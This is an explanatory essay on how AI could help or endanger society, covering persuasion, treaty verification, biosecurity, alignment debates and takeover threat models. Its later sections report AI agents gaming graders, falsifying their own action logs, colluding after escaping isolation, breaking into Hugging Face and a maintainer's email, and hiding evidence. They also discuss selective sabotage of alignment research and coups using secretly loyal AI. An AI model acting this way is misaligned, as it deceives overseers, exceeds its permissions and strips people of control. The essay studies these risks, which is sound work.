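AI persuasion can also change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a study of 14,779 UK adults, conversations with AI made people more likely to sign real petitions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that leading models changed political attitudes more than professional canvassers did. However, participants in such experiments have agreed to have a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average in Hackenburg's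 study, whereas voters mostly ignore political messages. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment with hidden persuasion, found little change. An AI-driven swing in an election is therefore less likely than the laboratory results suggest, though an assistant that someone consults every day for years could have more influence than a campaign.

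### Advice, deals and inspections

An AI policy adviser receives a question, the relevant data and a statement of what the government wants, and returns options with their likely effects. Its usefulness depends partly on how well it forecasts and on whether the government has stated its goals properly. For example, a minister who asks for the shortest possible hospital waiting list might receive a plan that shortens it by making it harder to join.

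Officials can also push an AI adviser into agreeing with them. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which users kept repeating a false statement to seven models. The most resistant model endorsed the falsehood in 0.08% of its replies, and the least resistant in 12.3%. A government that consults one model everywhere also risks repeating the same mistake everywhere. If five independent advisers each have a 10% chance of missing a danger, all five will miss it in one case out of 100,000, whereas five copies of one model may all miss it in 10% of cases. Good advice is also just as useful to an official who plans to stay in power illegally.

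In bargaining, an AI could take each side's private priorities and propose a deal that both prefer. Suppose two countries are negotiating a treaty. Country A puts 80% of its weight on frequent inspections and 20% on an early start, while country B puts 30% on few inspections and 70% on a late start. If they compromise halfway on both issues, each gets 50% of what it wants. If A gets its way on inspections and B on the start date, A gets 80% and B gets 70%. Human negotiators can miss such a trade because neither side wants to reveal what it cares about least. An AI could compare both sides' priorities in confidence and try far more combinations than a team of diplomats.

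But each side has a reason to lie to the AI. Country A could claim to care deeply about the start date, then demand something in return for giving way on it. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this problem has no general solution. When a buyer and a seller each keep private what the item is worth to them, and it is uncertain whether a sale would benefit both, no voluntary procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile sale happens unless an outsider subsidises it. This holds however capable the mediator is, though an AI that could check the parties' claims against their private records would leave them less room to lie.

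Better bargaining can also harm people who are not part of the negotiation. Two companies could use the same tool to fix prices at their customers' expense. Forethought warns that small groups could use coordination tools to take and keep power. It also warns that tools for making binding commitments could start a race to extort others with credible threats, or could commit humanity to choices before it is wise enough to make them.

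Many agreements fail because neither side can check that the other is complying without seeing its secrets. A human arms inspector remembers what is in a weapons laboratory, but an AI inspector could examine the laboratory's records on a sealed computer, report only whether they comply with the treaty, and then be erased. Both sides would have to trust that the software contained no hidden instructions and that the records were genuine. Enough yes-or-no answers can also reveal secrets. Twenty well-chosen questions can single out one possibility from about a million, so a treaty would have to limit the questions as well as the answers. Governments could also misuse this technology for surveillance, such as searching every home for political opponents.

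### Pandemics and software flaws

AI could help detect a pandemic by looking for unusual patterns in hospital records or in genetic material from sewage. Early warnings are valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every four days, a warning that comes 20 days sooner means 32 times fewer infections when the response begins.

Forethought also suggests using AI to screen orders for synthetic DNA, so that nobody can buy the parts of a dangerous virus. False alarms are the main difficulty. If one order in a million is dangerous and the screener wrongly flags 1% of harmless orders, staff must review about 10,000 false alarms for every real threat. A screener that flags fewer orders would reduce this work but may miss the dangerous one.

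Vaccines are harder to speed up, because design is already fast. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within two days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Testing, manufacturing and approval took most of the following year. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the US regulator's advisers met to consider the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the law requires 15 days' public notice of such meetings. AI could still help by preparing vaccines against whole families of viruses in advance. But the same knowledge of what makes a virus spread or evade immunity could help an attacker design a worse one, and attackers do not have to run clinical trials or make billions of doses.

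In computer security, AI can search a program's code for flaws, ideally demonstrating and repairing each one. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition that ended in August 2025, automated systems found and repaired flaws in widely used open-source programs, including some real flaws that nobody had known about. Attackers can find flaws in the same way and then write programs to exploit them.

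AI that finds software flaws could favour defenders in the long run, since a program has a limited number of flaws and its owners can search for them before releasing it. The transition is more dangerous because attackers can learn from a published repair where the flaw was and use AI to exploit it within hours, while hospitals and power companies may take months to update their systems. Some old devices cannot be updated at all. Finding flaws faster could therefore make such organisations less safe for a while, unless AI also helps them install repairs faster.

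### Whether wealth buys safety

AI might also reduce danger indirectly, by making societies richer. The economist Charles Jones argued in *Life and Growth* (2016) that as people get richer, they are willing to spend a growing share of their income on staying alive. Another thousand dollars makes little difference to someone who is already comfortable, but they have more to lose by dying than when they were poorer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, first alone and later with Philip Trammell, applied this idea to catastrophes that would end civilisation.

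The argument depends on an assumption about risk aversion. Economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar is proportional to c^(−γ), where c is a person's consumption and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of another dollar to them if γ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2. Greater wealth reliably leads to more safety only if γ is greater than 1, so that the value of extra consumption falls faster than consumption rises.

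A simplified version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model shows why. Suppose that the yearly hazard is proportional to A^α × x^β, where A is the level of technology and x is the share of output that people consume instead of spending it on safety. Better technology raises the hazard, and spending on safety lowers it. If society chooses x to balance consumption now against the value of surviving, and we treat that value as constant, then

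hazard ∝ A^(−(β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1))

The hazard falls as technology improves if γ is greater than 1 and β is greater than α, so safety spending must be effective enough to outweigh the new dangers. With α = 1, β = 2 and γ = 2, a society whose technology becomes eight times more productive consumes only twice as much. The share of output it consumes falls to a quarter of its earlier level, and its yearly hazard halves.

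Economists commonly use values of γ above 1, so the assumption about individuals is reasonable, but extending it to governments is doubtful. In this example, a society that had previously spent nothing on safety would end up spending three-quarters of its output on it, far more than any country spends on preventing catastrophes today. The model also assumes that a single planner acts for everyone. In reality, a country that pays for pandemic monitoring bears the whole cost while other countries get most of the benefit, and a company that slows down for safety may lose its market to a rival. Growth also funds weapons, and if AI brings wealth and danger within the same few years, governments may not have time to use the money to build working institutions.

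### What decides which tool comes first

A protective tool may be of little use if it arrives after the danger it was meant to prevent. Forethought thinks people can change the order in which AI tools arrive, because demand for a tool doesn't guarantee that someone builds it promptly. Companies will develop a profitable sales assistant as soon as they can, but an AI tool for checking treaty compliance has few customers. Someone who wanted that tool sooner could collect training data, design tests of its performance, or persuade a company to set aside computing power for it. Forethought expects such efforts to bring some tools forward by months and occasionally by years. When AI is improving quickly, a few months may be enough for a defence to arrive before the attack. Unlike a ban on dangerous tools, speeding up protective ones doesn't require everyone to agree.

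Computing power matters more as AI takes over the research. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that anyone willing to use enough of it will be able to build powerful truth-finding tools quickly. The same reasoning applies to tools for deception. Which kind is built first would then depend heavily on what a few AI companies and governments choose to fund.

Adoption tends to favour attackers. A criminal can use a new model on the day of its release, while a hospital has to test it, train staff and satisfy regulators. Protective tools therefore have to be ready well before their harmful counterparts. Developers could provide that time by giving a new model to vaccine researchers, or to the people who maintain important software, some months before anyone else. They can limit harmful persuasion more directly by training a model not to mislead people, which GPT-5.2 mostly refused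 to do. But this restrains only the people who use that developer's model, and Hackenburg's small model shows that a propagandist would need few resources.

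## How control could be lost, and whether AI can help keep it

An AI that designs vaccines or inspects weapons laboratories is useful only if it does what people want. The argument that highly capable systems could take control from humans has four steps. First, training rewards whatever scores well. Second, the resulting goals may differ from those developers intended. Third, capable agents gain from acquiring power, whatever their goals are. Fourth, once systems are capable enough, people can no longer correct a failure.

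### From a good score to a grab for power

Developers train an AI system by having a network of billions of adjustable numbers attempt tasks, scoring the results, and adjusting the numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. They don't write the system's goals into its code. The scores can come from automatic tests or from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano helped to invent, people rate a system's answers, and training makes the kind they rate highly more likely.

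Either way, the score is only a proxy for what developers want. A program can pass every test because it works, or because the AI that wrote it changed the tests. A confident wrong answer can please someone who can't check it. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton also says a system can produce answers people like without pursuing the goals they intended.

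It is less clear what such a system would end up wanting. *The Problem*, a statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, compares training with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people did not end up wanting descendants above all else. They want things like sweet and fatty food, which used to go along with good nutrition and now often harms them. An AI trained to be helpful might likewise end up wanting something that only went along with helpfulness during training, such as approval or a passing grade. The difference might not show while the system is weak and closely watched.

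MIRI divides the alignment problem in two. Outer alignment means choosing a goal that would be good for an AI to pursue, and inner alignment means getting the AI to adopt that goal. MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic problem, because developers cannot yet reliably give an AI even a badly chosen goal.

The comparison with evolution shows that such a mismatch is possible, but gives little indication of how likely it is. Nobody supervised human evolution, whereas developers can test a model for unwanted behaviour and retrain it. The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* that developers have far more control over their models than parents have over their children. But developers can only train away the faults they notice.

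The same ability that makes an AI useful could lead one with the wrong goals to seek power. To finish a long and difficult project, a system has to keep getting around obstacles. MIRI gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, which captures its opponent's pieces because that helps it win, not because it dislikes anyone. For an AI with a long-term goal, being switched off or having its goal changed is an obstacle, because nothing would then be working towards the original goal. Money, computers and influence help with almost any goal, and humans who might interfere are a problem even if the goal has nothing to do with them.

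This step is stronger the further ahead the AI's goals extend. A system whose only goal is to finish a task within the hour gains nothing from controlling a government, because getting control would take too long. But companies are deliberately building agents that can work for days or weeks, so this reassurance is likely to weaken.

The last step is about how developers learn from mistakes. They now release models, see what goes wrong and retrain them, which works as long as the model can't stop them. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides AI development into the time before AI could kill everyone or resist being aligned, and the time after. It argues that developers have to align the AI in the first period and that the alignment has to hold in the second, though they can never thoroughly test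 it under those conditions. MIRI compares this to judging whether someone would abuse real power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's version, and the replies

Many people find all four steps plausible, but Yudkowsky and Soares think they are close to certain. The leaders of MIRI put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon. The probabilities they assign to the four steps must average more than 97% for the product to exceed 90%.

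They give several reasons for this confidence. They expect superintelligence to follow soon after human-level AI, partly because transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. An AI that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person would do about two centuries of thinking every week. They also argue that most of the goals it might have would leave no room for humans, and that it would have no more reason to spare them than builders have to spare the weeds on a construction site. And an AI that knew it was too weak to win would behave well until it was strong enough, so developers could learn little from good behaviour in tests.

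MIRI accepts that slow experiments would hold back a rogue AI's inventions, as they hold back medical research. The delay would probably be shorter for an attacker, because an attacker can skip safety trials.

Barak rejects the sharp division between before and after, because AI abilities have grown continuously and different skills pass the human level at different times. He expects people to give AIs more responsibility bit by bit, from an intern's work to a manager's, and perhaps eventually a mayor's. He also expects smaller failures to come first, because it would be strange for models with a growing tendency to pursue their own aims in secret to hide it perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Society's defences would improve too, because the defenders would also be using AI. He thinks humanity could still fail, but only after missing many chances to avoid it.

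Critics who replied to Barak's essay say that gradual change doesn't remove the problem, because people can learn only from failures they survive. One of them supposes that AIs above ability level X can reliably hide their intentions, and that AIs can take over only at a much higher level, Y. Developers could then catch and study deceptive AIs only below X, but their safety methods would have to work all the way up to Y. The AIs they caught would also be a misleading sample, because they would be the ones that are bad at hiding their intentions.

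Much of the disagreement is about which of these levels AI reaches first. If AIs become able to do serious damage before they can hide their intentions well, people will see clumsy attempts and can respond. Another commenter points out that an AI with only a 10% chance of success might try anyway if it expected more powerful AIs with different goals to replace it. A failed attempt would be a clear warning, and people could still shut the system down or retrain it. Barak grants that once AIs run much of the world's infrastructure, they could cause a disaster on the scale of extinction if they all turned malicious at once, but he hopes that people will have reliable ways to monitor them by then.

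*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a repost of an essay by the AI company Mechanize, argues that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could refute. Mechanize has a commercial interest in rapid AI progress, but the complaint is partly fair. If good behaviour in today's models is no evidence of safety, no experiment on them could be reassuring. However, this would be true of any danger that appears only above a certain level of ability, so it doesn't show that the danger is unreal. One of Barak's critics proposes a test that developers could pass now: before building anything more capable, they should get their current models to almost never lie in their reasoning, delete users' code or answer requests they ought to refuse.

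### What AI systems did in 2025 and 2026

Developers were not close to passing that test. In its *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), METR describes reading models' written reasoning to catch them cheating on its evaluations. The models cheated despite knowing that users would not want them to, so the problem was not a simple misunderstanding that developers could have fixed with clearer instructions.

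Field reports a more elaborate case from a 2026 evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. A Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer stood in its way, it hid evidence of what it had done, broke into the maintainer's email, and had a second agent pose as an ordinary user to vouch for the request.

The most serious public case came in July 2026, when some of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI investigating on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them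 from one another. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test. They worked together to make the automatic grader accept false solutions, and broke into Hugging Face's computers mainly to learn how the grader worked. Within hours they had found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed the grader would also check how they had got them, and they wanted to get around that check. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set it up.

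This is strong evidence that training can produce agents that pursue a score at other people's expense. It also gives some support to the step about power, because the agents sought allies, information and access to other computers without being told to. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which is hard to explain as simple score-seeking. There is much less evidence that they wanted lasting power. These agents were also a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched.

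The agents did try to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained small fakes. Greenblatt's (2026) summary says that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive humans and were trying to fool the grader. But people rely on the same records when they investigate. Wijk and colleagues also had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable, so their counts are approximate.

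In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes that the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating publicly known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. This is her personal impression, not a measurement. She expects that within about six months, leading agents will be capable of running a hidden operation inside an AI company. They could then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring, and gain control as staff hand over more of the work. The agents in July made little effort to stay hidden, but Cotra worries that later ones could hide much better, so people may not get another warning this clear.

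Barak predicted visible failures well short of catastrophe, and this was one. But people did not respond quickly to the first signs. Greenblatt notes that, according to OpenAI, its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. Either nobody noticed for two months, or nobody fixed the problem in time. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of similar incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such cases and let outsiders investigate the worst.

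In November 2026, Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told an audience in Toronto that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover he means roughly what Carlsmith calls a full loss of control, in which people could no more stop the AI systems than an ordinary person could stop the US military. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano puts the chance of this at about 50% if development continues as fast as possible, and that he thinks many people would be reasonably likely to die during the takeover or soon afterwards.

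In an interview a few days later, *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) asked Christiano to estimate the risk of an AI takeover in the coming year. Christiano said it was closer to 10% than to 1%, and that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. Assuming a takeover requires superintelligence, these figures imply about a 30% chance of takeover if superintelligence arrives that soon. That chance is alarming, but far below MIRI's figure. Christiano's estimates are the rough judgements of one well-informed person, and nobody has a track record of predicting AI takeovers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen. Christiano also wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft,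 and admits that few people agree.

According to Patel, Christiano thinks no current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AIs will work out the solution while they are rapidly improving.

### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith develops this hope into a strategy in the fourth essay of his series, which describes two feedback loops. In the first, capable AI systems help build more capable ones. In the second, developers use the AI systems they can safely control to make the next ones safe, then use those for the same purpose. The aim is for the second loop either to outpace the first or to restrain it.

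The second loop works by strengthening what Carlsmith calls three security factors:

- Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI safely. AI can help by doing alignment research, and by securing computer systems so that a rogue AI has nowhere to escape to.
- Risk evaluation is the ability to measure and forecast how dangerous a given system would be. AI can design tests and make forecasts, which are good training material because events show whether they were right.
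- Capability restraint is the ability to steer, slow or stop development when safety requires it. AI can help rivals to negotiate and to check that each is keeping its promises.

Progress on safety extends what Carlsmith calls the safety range, the range of AI capability that developers can build and use without losing control. The danger comes when the capability frontier, the capability of the most advanced systems in existence, moves beyond that range.

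Suppose that ability starts at 100 and grows by 10% a month, while the safety range starts at 150 and grows by 5% a month (all these numbers are invented). Ability overtakes the safety range after t months, where

100 × 1.10^t = 150 × 1.05^t, so t = ln 1.5 ÷ ln(1.10 ÷ 1.05) ≈ 8.7

At that point both stand at about 229. Small changes to the assumptions make a large difference:

| Change to the example | When ability overtakes the safety range |
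|---|---|
| No change | 8.7 months |
| Ability grows by 5% a month | Never |
| The safety range grows by 10% a month | Never |
| The safety range starts at 125, but developers think it is 150 | 4.8 months |
| The growth rate of ability rises by one percentage point each month | 5.9 months |
| Both growth rates rise by one percentage point each month | 9.0 months |

If ability grows half as fast, it does not overtake the safety range, which stays 50% ahead. Doubling the growth of the safety range works equally well. Developers who overestimate the safety range lose control almost four months before they expect to, so risk evaluation matters even if it makes no system safer by itself.

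In the last two rows, AI speeds up research. If it speeds up only work on ability, the crossing comes almost three months earlier. If it adds equally to the growth of the safety range, the crossing returns to roughly its original date. When safety starts out growing more slowly, the crossing can be avoided only if safety work gains more from AI than work on ability does, and the two growth rates meet before the initial margin runs out.

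The example makes two simplifications, and Carlsmith accepts that both leave out important detail. In reality ability is uneven, and a commenter on Carlsmith's essay objects that each developer has a different safety range. A careless company whose safety range started at 120 would lose control in under four months, however careful its rivals were.

### The zone where AI is useful but not yet overpowering

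AI labour can only help if it becomes useful early enough. Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AIs can greatly strengthen the security factors but cannot overpower humanity, given the defences in place. In the same example, suppose that AIs become that useful at 130 and could overpower humanity at 200. At 10% growth a month, developers have about four and a half months in the sweet spot, and at 5% they have almost nine. Better computer security or stronger defences against engineered diseases could raise the upper limit, and raising it to 250 would add over two months at the faster rate.

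Ability reaches 200 after about 7.3 months, when the safety range is still 214. From then until ability overtakes the safety range at 8.7 months, the AIs could overpower humanity, and people are safe only because the AIs don't want to. Carlsmith finds this position much more frightening. He thinks anyone who builds superintelligent agents will probably have to enter it eventually, and should first make enough progress on shaping what AIs want.

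Carlsmith argues that if people can slow development for only a limited time, it makes sense to spend much of that time in the sweet spot, when AI labour can make better use of each month. He doesn't think this argument is decisive. Early attempts at slowing down might make later ones easier, because governments and companies would have had practice. And a company that rushes towards dangerous capabilities while promising to slow down at the last moment gives others good reason to doubt its promise.

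The sweet spot may not exist, because the skills needed for first-rate alignment research, such as finding weaknesses in complicated systems and predicting how other minds will behave, are also useful for escaping control. If it does exist, it could be so narrow that development passes through it in weeks, or developers might not recognise when they are in it. The July break-in suggests that its upper limit depends heavily on ordinary security, since the agents used a communication channel that OpenAI hadn't meant to give them.

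### Research that is hard to grade

Carlsmith considers alignment research the most important use of AI labour. The goal in the fifth essay is an AI that can safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one should be no harder than aligning a superintelligence directly, because people who could align a superintelligence unaided could also align a weaker research AI, then benefit from its help. People might manage to align the weaker AI even if they could never align a superintelligence on their own.

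A task is much easier to automate if developers can tell when the AI has done it well. Some work can be graded with a number, such as the speed of a program. Much alignment research is harder to grade but resembles normal science. Researchers can, for example, train a model in a new way and measure whether it lies less. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating this kind of research, because people have a good record of judging scientific experiments. But some questions can't be safely tested, such as whether an AI that is honest while it is weak will stay honest once it could take over. People can only think through the arguments on these questions, and alignment researchers already disagree about which existing work is good. Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental research first, then using it to develop and test better ways of checking the rest.

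Some of the experimental part already works. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) had AI agents retrain models to remove one known fault at a time, such as deception, flattery or giving in to users who try to get around the rules. In one experiment, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples, bringing its alignment scores close to those of the version Anthropic released. Published recipes for aligning freely downloadable models use hundreds or thousands of times as many examples.

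The result is encouraging because a weaker model improved a stronger one, which is what the safety loop requires. But the experiment covered only ten faults, all of which people already knew about and could measure, and the paper warns that the finding does not extend to alignment in general. Superintelligence might have faults that nobody has thought to look for.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this gap could be disastrous even if the AIs are trying to help. Researchers can't directly measure whether a very advanced AI is aligned, so they rely on indirect evidence, such as its performance on honesty tests, and judge how strong that evidence is. Errors in AI research may be harder to spot than errors in human research. AIs may also produce far more research, with hidden connections between the results. For example, if fifty studies all find that a system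 is safe but rely on the same flawed honesty test, they provide little more evidence than one. Developers could then receive a long, careful and mistaken argument for releasing a dangerous system.

Mistakes can also carry over if each generation of AI helps to certify the next. If each hand-over has a 95% chance of being sound, the chance that ten in a row are sound is only about 60%. People would have to keep checking the work independently, which becomes harder as they become less able to follow it.

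Other AIs might do some of the checking, but they are not yet very good at it. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that current research agents were not good enough at pinpointing where cheating had occurred. This is a serious limitation, because rewarding research agents for results gives them a clear incentive to cheat. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* describes one trick, in which an agent secretly uses the data from a test in a way that gets past automated review.

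### Systems that withhold effort

The argument so far assumes that the AIs are trying to produce good research. An AI that wanted power would have a reason to do alignment research badly, because good research might lead people to change its goals. Carlsmith worries about selective sabotage, in which AIs work hard on making their successors more capable but hold back or spoil work on making them safe. The capability loop would then speed up while the safety loop appeared to be running normally.

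Developers can look for sabotage by testing an AI on problems whose answers they already know, or by comparing its alignment research with its work on equally difficult problems in other fields. A large gap would be suspicious, but it could also mean that alignment research is harder to grade and that developers have therefore trained the AI less well at it. Weak grading makes sabotage harder to detect as well as more tempting.

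Developers can also have one AI check another's work, ideally without either knowing who the other is. The break-in at Hugging Face gives reason to doubt this approach. Agents that OpenAI had tried to isolate found one another, cooperated, and sometimes made sacrifices for the group. If the two AIs are copies of the same model, or if different models come to trust each other more than they trust people, the reviewer may help hide faults in the work.

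An AI doesn't need to be superintelligent to do research as well as a top human expert. Carlsmith argues that developers only have to get honest work out of systems at about that level, which should be easier than outwitting a superintelligence intent on sabotage. They would still have to succeed before more capable systems arrived.

### Too little time

AI may learn to speed up capability research before it can speed up alignment research. Training an AI to improve a benchmark score is easier than training it to produce a sound argument about the motives of future systems. Alignment is also a young field, with relatively few experts to give feedback and few examples of excellent work. Carlsmith considers this difference in timing one of the most serious practical problems with his plan.

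Human checking also limits the speed of alignment research, much as clinical trials limit the speed of medicine. If people need to do a tenth of the work themselves because they don't trust AI to judge the results, six months of research would achieve at most what people alone would achieve in five years. Capability research might be slowed less, because automatic tests can grade more of the work. Dropping the human checks would save time but remove the main protection against misleading results and sabotage.

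Companies would also have to devote enough money, staff and computing power to the work. In 2023, OpenAI announced a team that planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. MIRI recounts that the company disbanded the team ten months later, after several resignations and complaints that the team had received too few resources. Carlsmith also acknowledges that a company could use the promise that future AIs will solve alignment as an excuse to build them sooner.

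### Whether human progress must come first

MIRI considers it unsound to use unaligned AI to align superintelligence, because alignment research is so complex that an AI able to do it well would already be dangerous. People would therefore need to solve the alignment problem before they could trust an AI to solve it. Carlsmith quotes Connor Leahy and colleagues, who call this an "ordering error" because such plans assume that the AIs become aligned at some point but don't explain how.

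A stronger version of this view is that even human researchers, as they are, are not capable enough to solve alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares said in early 2024 that humanity should instead look for ways to enhance human intelligence, for example by running detailed copies of human brains on computers, and leave alignment to the enhanced humans. Enhanced humans might have human values from the start, but the technology could take decades, and everyone would have to hold back from building superintelligence in the meantime.

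Carlsmith supports cautious work on enhancement and agrees that slowing down is very important, but he doubts that the world could sustain a pause that long. He thinks it would be foolish to give up the most powerful tool available before seriously trying to use it. If a long pause is achievable, relying on humans for the main breakthroughs looks much better, because there is less need to trust AIs with work that people can't check. If it isn't, alignment research at human speed will probably fall behind.

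For now, human and AI researchers do best together. *Aligning Autoresearch* studied how people direct research agents in designing new benchmarks, and found that humans are still pivotal, especially in coming up with ideas. In the experiments on Claude Opus 4.8, people likewise chose which faults the agents should fix. A harder test would be to hide an unfamiliar fault in a model and ask the agents to find it without telling them what to look for. Success would weaken the claim that AI can help only after people have solved the main problem, but it wouldn't show that the agents could find a fault in a more capable system that was trying to hide it.

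## Why AI that follows orders would not be enough

Even if alignment research succeeds and developers can build superintelligence that does what people tell it to do, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some problems to arrive before it can help. They also think some solutions will work only if people start on them beforehand. They therefore reject what they call the "all or nothing" view. Many people who expect superintelligence hold this view, which is that either AI takes over and no other problem matters, or it stays under control and people use it to solve their remaining problems. An obedient AI could also do harm if the person giving it orders has harmful aims.

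### A century of decisions in ten years

In MacAskill and Moorhouse's thought experiment, the events of 1925 to 2025 happen in ten years, and Kennedy's 20-minute deadline is one of many rushed decisions. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts roughly seven months. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, has less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations with his brother, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a very different and much riskier course.

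The danger comes from speeding up technology while people stay as they are. If human thought had sped up tenfold too, history would have run faster with the same results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest picturing the real twentieth century with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers could help, but leaders would still need time to understand the advice and agree on what to do, and elections would keep to their usual timetable.

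The missile crisis may be a misleading example, because its pace depended largely on ships at sea and letters between leaders, which faster research would not speed up. A similar standoff might still take two weeks, but governments would have far more to deal with at once. In the compressed century, a nuclear close call happens more than once a year on average, and every year also brings a decade's worth of new weapons and legal questions.

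### Seizing power with loyal machines

Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes three ways in which advanced AI could remove this limit:

- A leader could replace people with machines that obey only that leader. For example, a government might hurriedly buy military robots that follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when they conflict.
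- AI systems could have secret loyalties. The head of an AI company could order its AI workforce to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems. Each generation would pass it on to the next, until some of them were running an army's weapons.
- A few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to design weapons or hack into the army's. They might not need to control much of the army. Some past coups succeeded with a few battalions, because the plotters stopped other units from intervening.

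Better alignment doesn't close any of these routes, and a plotter would find reliably obedient AI more useful than unreliable AI.

Armies are cautious, though, and courts and voters would probably insist that military AI follow the law. Forethought accepts that AI systems won't be blindly loyal to leaders by default, but worries that competition with other countries could rush deployment. It recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup.

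Dividing control in this way is an old defence against coups. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) adds that it works only if no single group can block every means of recovery. A country might be able to stop a coup by a court order to switch off the robots, by a second force with different robots, or by a general strike. But if both robot forces run on one company's computers, and that company's AI can also do the strikers' jobs, whoever controls the company can defeat all three. The paper also considers a gradual consolidation of power probably more plausible than a coup. This seems right, because a president who replaces officials with loyal AI one department at a time never has to ask soldiers to choose sides on a particular day.

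A country with a large lead in AI might also try to dominate others. Nuclear weapons could deter it, but Amodei isn't confident that they would. The country might use AI to find nuclear submarines, or gain control over others through surveillance and propaganda, without any single act that would justify a nuclear response. A balance of power between several countries would prevent conquest, but each government could still use AI to repress its own people.

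### Weapons that arrive before defences

Obedient AI could also help people who want to cause mass deaths. Amodei argues that few people have so far had both the ability and the motive. Someone able to make a biological weapon has usually spent years in training and has a career to lose, while the people most eager to kill strangers tend to lack the skill and discipline to make one. An AI that guided an average person through the work would remove this protection. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that AI models might already be doubling or tripling the chance of success in some relevant areas.

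New weapons could be dangerous in the hands of governments too. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that ten billion armed drones the size of a large beetle, more than one for every person alive, would fit in one large aircraft hangar. Some defences are also destabilising. A state with reliable missile defences could launch a nuclear attack without fearing retaliation, so its rivals might strike before it finished building them.

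Defenders could use the same AI, but in biology they start at a disadvantage because a disease spreads by itself, while people have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment across whole populations. Amodei therefore relies mainly on prevention, including filters that block dangerous answers. These filters account for nearly 5% of the running costs of some Anthropic models, which gives less careful companies a reason to leave them out.

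Amodei takes most seriously the objection that hardly anyone who could carry out such an attack would do so. The work might take months, the attacker might catch the disease, and a plague doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. But the objection holds only if this reluctance is almost universal. Suppose that 30,000 specialists can make such a weapon today and that one in a million of them tries each year, which amounts to one attempt every 33 years. If AI gave 30 million people the same ability and they were equally likely to try, there would be 30 attempts a year. Even if 99 out of 100 of these attackers gave up, there would still be a serious attempt about every three years. These numbers are invented, but they show why a large increase in the number of capable people is dangerous even if nearly all of them are harmless.

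### Losing influence without a fight

People could also lose control of their future without anyone attacking them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures mostly serve people today because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, boycotting companies or going on strike, and, less visibly, because these systems can't run without human work. Shops sell coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers earn their money by doing useful work. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

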